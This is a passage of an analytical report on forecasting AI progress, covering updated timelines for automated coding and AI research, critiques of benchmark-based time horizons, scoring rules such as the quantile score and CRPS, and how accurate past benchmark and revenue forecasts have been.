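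Lifland replied that the critique had found real errors, which the authors corrected, but defended faster-than-exponential growth as plausible. Some contributors to the project had also disagreed from the start. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), whose company FutureSearch had contributed to the scenario, published their dissent in April 2025 in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*.

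AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the older model did. The group attributed much of the difference to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. After news articles discussed the change, the group published a post in January 2026 to correct common misunderstandings. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the post showed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for artificial general intelligence had shifted gradually, not dramatically.

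Lifland had not fully trusted the old model either. It gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly stronger than AC, but Lifland set a median of 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 Lifland judged that 2030 looked more accurate, and again chose a later date than the model's, though by a smaller margin.

### August 2026: measuring the speed-up instead

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two weaknesses of the time-horizon method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate. The update therefore adds two other ways to locate the milestone.

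Their preferred measure is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that the quantity (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months,

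which gives May 2028. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The threshold is therefore much less of a problem than with time horizons.

Current uplift is harder to estimate than a time horizon. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the study probably understated the speed-up because some developers who expected AI to help with their tasks declined to take part or left those tasks out. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4 in an April survey. The formula gives AC in spring 2030 from a starting value of 1.04 and in September 2027 from 4, so the uncertainty is now in the starting value rather than the threshold.

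The growth rate also relies on self-reports. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which is 3.6 doublings of (uplift − 1), or about one every two months. The first figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code, and the second was a different kind of average. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the model used in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

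Revenue was the other new measure. So far, the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the forecaster guesses what a company's revenue would be when it reaches AC. The authors expected revenue growth to slow and used a median growth rate of five to seven times a year. They gave uplift the most weight in their combined forecast.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the authors considered somewhat encouraging. That agreement is not three independent results, since one person chose the parameters for all of them and the authors acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The combined forecasts still differed greatly between authors:

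| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Since April, Kokotajlo's median had moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about half a year earlier. Their early dates are only five months apart, but their late dates differ by 40 years. Part of the late tail comes from adjustments outside the model. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60% to allow for factors the model leaves out.

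New data may not narrow these ranges. An author told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that another year of results should reduce the uncertainty on average, but evidence for a later date could increase it, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

The August update also made the forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some authors had already been assuming this and others had not thought much about it, so a small part of any change in the medians may come from the new condition.

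### METR's simpler model

In February 2026 a METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. According to the *Progress Report*, the simplified version forecasts near-full automation of AI research and development, a wider field than coding. Forecasting near-full rather than full automation avoids a difficulty that the AI Futures Model has to solve with another assumption.

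In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, the curve would never reach full automation, so AI Futures Project sets the ceiling above 100% and dates full automation to when the curve crosses 100%. For a ceiling A, this happens −ln(A − 1) time units after the curve's midpoint, where one unit is the time in which the ratio of the curve's height to its distance from the ceiling grows 2.7-fold. A ceiling of 105% gives 3.0 units and a ceiling of 101% gives 4.6, so a small difference in an unobservable number lengthens the wait after the midpoint by about half. The time to 95% automation depends much less on the ceiling, at 2.3 units for a ceiling of 105% and 2.8 for 101%.

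A simpler model has fewer such settings, so it is easier to see what drives the date. But a date for near-full automation of research is not directly comparable with one for AC. Research includes choosing experiments as well as writing code, while "near-full" automation is a lower standard than replacing every engineer.

### November 2026: a new milestone and much earlier dates

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shifted their focus to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They all expected SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Lifland's median moved further, from about 2030 to 2027.

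The main reason was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The authors converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The model had been wrong about the present, so the authors tried several simpler extrapolations alongside it:

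| Method | Forecast for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extrapolated at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

The first row's forecast comes from discarding simulated futures that contradict the record. Fewer than 4% of the runs in Kokotajlo's version reached the observed speed-up, so the forecast depends on the model's most extreme parameter settings, which nobody had much reason to check. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May gave a later date, because it removed runs in which AI's help was growing faster.

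Most of the evidence in the table also comes from one company. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the scale behind the automation levels, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area. SAR requires close to full autonomy across the whole job, and the data contain no trend at that level to extend.

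OpenAI's data suggest a smaller change. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI since August 2025. That is less than 1.2 times Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024, though the two figures use different models and periods. OpenAI's specialists also said that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. This is in some tension with preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by Halstead in August, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

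thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that the dates should move earlier but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. On thezvi's view, many of those revising their forecasts were catching up with evidence available months earlier. If so, the size of the November shift says more about the earlier forecasts than about what happened that autumn.

### Tasks on a benchmark and tasks at work

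Every method that starts from METR's horizon assumes that success on METR's tasks is informative about real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that such success tells us very little. The tasks are scored automatically, rarely penalize a single mistake, and involve no other agents. When METR's original study divided its tasks by how messy they were, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin also notes that the human times were based on an average of about three successful attempts per task, by people METR found mostly through its staff's professional networks. These objections are stronger against the level of the horizon than against its growth, because a constant error in the human times does not change the doubling time.

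Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the benchmark with records of work inside companies. At 80% success, Naam estimates that AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that the gap is growing, so a few more doublings would not close it.

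OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for tasks in two ranges of length. METR's formula for the success curve can convert these rates into time horizons if each range is represented by its geometric midpoint, about 2.8 hours for one and 5.7 hours for the other.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
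| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace that Lifland assumed for the benchmark. The 80% horizon grew much more slowly, doubling in about 18 months. OpenAI's figures therefore support Naam's claim about 80% success but not a general claim that real-world progress is slow. In this calculation, models improved much more on long tasks than the 80% horizon suggests, but still often failed on short ones.

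The 80% figures are fragile because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 30% instead of 35%, the formula would have given an 80% horizon of 36 minutes, more than double the figure it gives at 35%. Naam's 16 minutes comes from OpenAI's fuller data and does not depend on this extrapolation. Google released a chart for only one period, so there is no comparable trend to check.

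The best reply to Naam is that forecasters already expected a gap in level. METR times capable newcomers, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the field and the project may work up to ten times faster. Adjusting for that would leave a gap of about three to four times, or roughly two doublings. Even the full gap of 33 to 41 times is 5.0 to 5.4 doublings, which would delay a date by 20 to 21 months at a doubling every four months. Forecasters who already allow for the gap, for example by requiring a year-long horizon for a job made mostly of shorter tasks, do not need to add this delay.

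A longer requirement does not help if the gap keeps growing, but four months of data cannot establish that it will. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If researchers hand over harder work as an agent improves, the measured success rate will rise more slowly than the agent's ability. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks avoids this problem.

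OpenAI's figures also show why an average success rate is a poor guide to AC. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks that involved launching them, and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. A company that lost all its engineers would need agents to do all of these kinds of work, so the date of AC depends on the slowest area.

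More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in OpenAI's earlier data needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Tasks completed with human help are evidence that AI speeds up engineers (uplift), but not that a company could do without them.

Companies can also declare a milestone themselves. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Both statements can be true because the definition doesn't specify a success rate or how much direction a person may give. OpenAI aims to have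 an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a forecaster needs to decide what success rate and how much human direction would count before putting a probability on that date.

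## How accurate these forecasts have been

Forecasters have published forecasts of benchmark scores, with ranges and deadlines, since at least 2021. Many of those deadlines have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with the actual scores. We can't yet do this for forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

### Scoring a range

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to each of 100 unrelated events is well calibrated at that level if about 70 of them happen. The matching measure for forecasts given as ranges is *coverage*, the share of ranges that contain the outcome, which should be about 80% for 80% ranges.

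Coverage alone is easy to game. Someone who answers "0% to 100%" on eight benchmark questions and "1% to 2%" on two others will probably get 80% coverage without knowing anything about AI. A good scoring rule therefore rewards narrow ranges too. The *quantile score* does this by charging a loss for each percentile that the forecaster states. If q is the forecast for percentile level τ and y is the outcome, the loss is

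τ · (y − q) when y is at or above q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) when y is below q.

For a 90th percentile, the penalty is 9 if the outcome is ten points above q and 1 if it is ten points below. Lower totals are better. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting honestly. Raising q slightly increases the penalty by 1 − τ per point if the outcome is lower and reduces it by τ per point if the outcome is higher. These effects balance on average only when the forecaster believes the chance of a lower outcome is τ.

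Suppose two people forecast a benchmark score, both with a median of 62%, but one gives a much narrower range.

| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | Losses if the score is 82% | Average | Losses if the score is 63% | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55%, 62%, 70% | 2.7, 10.0, 10.8 | 7.8 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 40%, 62%, 85% | 4.2, 10.0, 0.3 | 4.8 | 2.3, 0.5, 2.2 | 1.7 |

The narrow range does better by one point if the score is 63% and worse by three points if it is 82%. If these were the only possible outcomes, the narrow range would do better on average only if the chance of 63% was above three in four. Anyone who compared only the medians with the outcome would rate the two forecasters equally.

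Averaging this loss over every percentile and doubling it gives the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, and the bracket equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS has the same units as the quantity being forecast. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute difference between that number and the outcome.

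### The AI Digest survey for 2025

From late 2024, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About three-quarters of respondents (73%) reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Because these respondents follow AI closely and expect a lot from it, their accuracy may not be typical of other forecasters.

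Half of the survey was about five benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer use. The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024, while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain as a share of actual gain | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
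| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% | 77% |

The medians were almost exact on two benchmarks and 20 points too low on Cybench. Four of the five outcomes were above their medians. If each outcome were equally likely to land above or below its median, independently of the others, four or more would land above 19% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too low.

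An accurate median forecast can hide large errors. On FrontierMath, the combined median of 40% was almost exactly right because two groups of forecasters erred in opposite directions. The median of forecasts made before o3 was about 30% below the final result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it.

Across the five benchmarks, 557 of the 684 valid 80% ranges (81%) contained the outcome. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because the ranges depend on just five outcomes and one surprising result can make many of them miss at once. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the share of ranges counted as correct for that benchmark may be based on the lower score.

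The five outcomes are not independent. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, set the final scores on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and both would probably have been lower if Anthropic had released it six weeks later. If the errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. One year of results can therefore be enough to identify a wildly overconfident forecaster, but not to distinguish 80% coverage from 65%.

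Coverage was worst on a non-benchmark question, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the actual figure.

### Why the forecasts missed

Epoch AI read the explanations that some respondents had left. On Cybench, many argued that the benchmark was hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would suggest dangerous hacking abilities. Forecasts of published scores also depend on whether companies choose to publish them, and the forecasters overestimated the companies' caution.

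On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, forecasts were too high. Respondents argued that companies would train specifically for the benchmark and that scores rise quickly in the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and is puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. Probably only 5% to 10% of the questions are faulty. Together, the models had solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many.

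Some people forecast RE-Bench scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82, which is the average of the maximum scores on its seven tasks. The outcome of 1.13 is also imperfect because it is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which were not tested, might have scored higher.

Epoch AI's analyst also overestimated progress on FrontierMath, predicting in May 2025 that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by December. The analyst wrongly assumed that models would solve nearly all of the benchmark's "graduate-level" questions, but those difficulty labels only loosely predict what AI can do. The analyst also read too much into o3, which had raised the best score from 2% to about 25% less than two months after the benchmark's release. The 25% came from OpenAI's own testing. In Epoch AI's tests, which decided the outcome, o3 scored at most about 19%,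 so many respondents started from a figure that was too high.

A low starting value also explains about half of the revenue miss. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times as much. The rest of the miss came from growth, which was 4.75-fold rather than the 3.4-fold the forecast implied.

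Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The median forecasts averaged 0.26 on these three questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The organisers couldn't resolve a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

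The survey's organisers ranked the forecasters against each other, so a high rank did not require accurate forecasts. Ajeya Cotra came third despite overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Cotra registered these forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. Cotra's revenue forecast of $17 billion was little better than the median.

Cotra noted that this was the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. Lowering the next year's benchmark forecasts in response would have been another mistake, since Cotra's January 2026 forecast for METR's time horizon soon looked too low.

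Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. Their scores on the benchmark questions averaged −0.014 and +0.059, respectively, while individual totals ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference is well within chance. AI Futures Project suggested that accurate benchmark medians would "naively" put the world on track for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median date. That inference is weak, because people with much later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well.

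### Earlier forecasts for language models were too low

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts for four benchmarks, two of which, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. The best models then scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and 44% on MMLU. The forecasters expected scores of 12.7% and 57.1% by June 2022, but the actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. Google published Minerva, the model behind the MATH result, in the last days before the deadline, so the MATH forecast would have looked much better if Google had published it a week later.

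The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions about world events. In 2025 it compared their forecasts with AI results on three benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and AI experts had given them 21.4%, 25.0% and 43.5%. Superforecasters had also put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

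Both groups were too cautious, and the people with the better general record were further off. These four misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent ones would be, because all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. The institute now also regularly surveys several hundred experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, but many of the panel's questions run to 2027 or 2030 and have not resolved yet.

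### Testing the ECI interval on new models

Epoch AI built its 90% band for the ECI from data as of 1 September 2026 and extended it to 1 January 2027, so models released later can be used to test it. The band ran from 162.0 to 170.8 on 3 September and from 162.5 to 171.5 two weeks later. On 16 September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1, which was not in the 1 September data, at 164. Both scores were inside the band and within about a point of its central line.

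According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company first gave the model to a limited set of organisations and opened it to subscribers over the following days. Using either date as the release date gives the same result, because the line rises by only about a quarter of a point a week.

But falling inside the band was an easy test. The band is for record-setting models, and a new record had to beat 162.5, which was already at or above the band's lower edge. Astra could miss only by scoring above 171, about seven points more than Fable 5.1, and the largest gain between records since September 2024 was o1's six points. The closeness of Astra's score to the trend line is better evidence for the trend than its falling inside the band.

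A harder test uses past records. For each record from GPT-5 onward, the table shows the 90% interval that the textbook formula gives for a line fitted only to the earlier reasoning-model records.

| Next record | Forecast | 90% range | Actual score | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 150.5 | ± 4.0 | 150.0 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 152.6 | ± 3.1 | 150.3 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | ± 3.2 | 153.1 | 0.0 |
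| GPT-5.2 Pro | 153.9 | ± 2.7 | 155.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | ± 2.6 | 156.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.2 | ± 2.3 | 158.6 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | ± 2.3 | 161.7 | +2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.8 | ± 2.5 | 162.5 | +0.7 |

Seven of the eight scores fell inside the 90% range, close to the 7.2 expected on average, and GPT-5.5 Pro missed it by less than a tenth of a point. The forecasts were typically off by 1.4 points, or about five weeks of progress. The line was also accurate over a longer gap. When fitted to the nine records up to December 2025, it gives 164.3 for mid-September 2026, with a range from 161.0 to 167.5, and Astra scored 166.

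A band as wide as the one Epoch AI published, which is nearly twice the width of the textbook range, would have contained all eight results. It would also have contained the results for Fable 5.1 and Astra, making ten out of ten. A true 90% band would contain all ten about 35% of the time, so ten out of ten is not enough evidence that the published band is too wide.

The test uses scores as Epoch AI reported them in September 2026, but scores can change after a model's release. This weakness also affects real forecasts. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July, The Decoder reported an ECI of 159, but the September data give it 161.59, a rise of about 2.6 points, or two months of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 161.06 to 162 between 1 and 16 September, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154 in January to 153.06.

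If Astra's score rose with Sol's, it would be about 165 on the scale used to build the band, and the conclusion would be the same. Epoch AI also says that it may revisit the two models that set the scale. A forecaster can get a clean test by saving a copy of the data on the day of the forecast and scoring new models against that copy.

The last two months of the test are harder to judge because Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method on 4 November. It kept the scores of its two anchor models fixed, but the score of any model above 150 can still change. The September verdict would hold even if the new method added three points to Astra's score, because Astra would still be inside the band.

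Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* covers the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 around 10 November. A week later, Epoch AI named it and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index. The old band for 12 November ran from 164.5 to 174.1. Any model that beat GPT-6 Astra's 166 was already above the lower edge, so once again only an extremely high score, above 174.1, could have counted as a miss.

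### How forecasts for 2026 are doing

Cotra's January median forecast of 169 for the best ECI score at the end of 2026 still looks accurate. The forecast roughly extended the recent trend, so this is mostly a success for simple extrapolation.

The same forecast was much less accurate for an individual benchmark than for the general index. Cotra calculated that an ECI of 169 would correspond to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, and used the index in the same way to forecast Tier 4. Because Tier 4 is harder, the implied score for it must have been below 85%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4 with an ECI of only 166.

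AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, covering benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its questions depend on results up to the end of the year, so its forecasts could only be scored provisionally in early December. METR's 16-hour ceiling makes the time-horizon question even harder to score.

### AI systems as forecasters

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six AI models forecast scientific advances, a skill related to forecasting AI progress. The models answered 17,429 questions based on 4,760 advances published in eight disciplines between January 2024 and March 2026. They had to judge whether an advance would happen, choose the method that would achieve it, propose a solution of their own, and predict the date. The main results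 come from events after each model's training data ended.

GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right only 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen at all. None of the six models did better than 53% on that question, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. Models given web search restricted to earlier information improved, but a large gap remained.

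On average, all six models predicted dates that were too late. GPT-5.4 was 9.5 months late, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 12.6 months late and GPT-4o was almost three years late. In one example, GPT-5.4 predicted a finding about opioid receptors for November 2029, but researchers published it in December 2025. Llama 3.3, an older open model, had the smallest average error, at 4.9 months, although it was the worst of the six at choosing methods.

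Some of this lateness comes from how the researchers chose the events. The date questions include only advances that had happened by March 2026, so even an ideal forecaster would appear to predict dates that are too late. For example, a forecaster who gives an advance an even chance of arriving by 2028 may be perfectly calibrated, but the test includes only the cases in which it arrived early. The yes-or-no questions avoid this flaw because they also include altered versions of the findings that did not come true, so the chance-level results there are stronger evidence of poor forecasting.

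Wu and colleagues scored each date by e^(−0.1·|Δt|), where Δt is the error in months. An exact answer scores 1 and a six-month error scores 0.55. This rule rewards a single accurate guess and gives no credit for a range that reflects uncertainty, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model could produce a calibrated distribution of crossing dates.

The test also contains no forecasts of benchmark scores. A benchmark series gives a forecaster a trend to extend, which an individual discovery usually doesn't. The models tested are behind the current best, with GPT-5.4 about ten ECI points below GPT-6 Astra. So the results are a reason to check an AI's date forecasts against a fitted trend, but they don't show how well the newest models would forecast benchmark scores.

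### Which errors repeat

Forecasters have most consistently erred by underestimating gains on benchmarks where scores started low, as they did with MATH in 2022 and with Cybench and OSWorld in 2025. Their clearest overestimate in the 2025 survey was for SWE-bench Verified, where scores had already passed 70%. The last points on a test depend on hard or faulty questions, so forecasters who expect earlier rapid gains to continue predict scores that are too high. This explanation fits the record, but one well-documented overestimate is weak evidence for a general rule.

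Outdated starting values have repeatedly pushed forecasts down. Some respondents in the 2025 survey started from 55% on SWE-bench Verified because the organisers updated the figure to 72% only several weeks after launch. The revenue question also began with an old number. Checking the latest value and its date is easier than improving the growth rate estimate, and would have halved the error on the revenue question.

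Forecasters also expected the benchmarks to improve at more similar rates than they did. On the logit scale, the median forecasts for 2025 implied gains of 0.7 to 1.5 on the four benchmarks scored as percentages, but the actual gains ranged from 0.5 to 2.1. Progress was half as fast as forecast on SWE-bench Verified, nearly twice as fast on Cybench, and almost exactly as forecast on FrontierMath. With errors of that size, a milestone that the median forecast put 12 months away would arrive anywhere from about six months to two years after the forecast was made.
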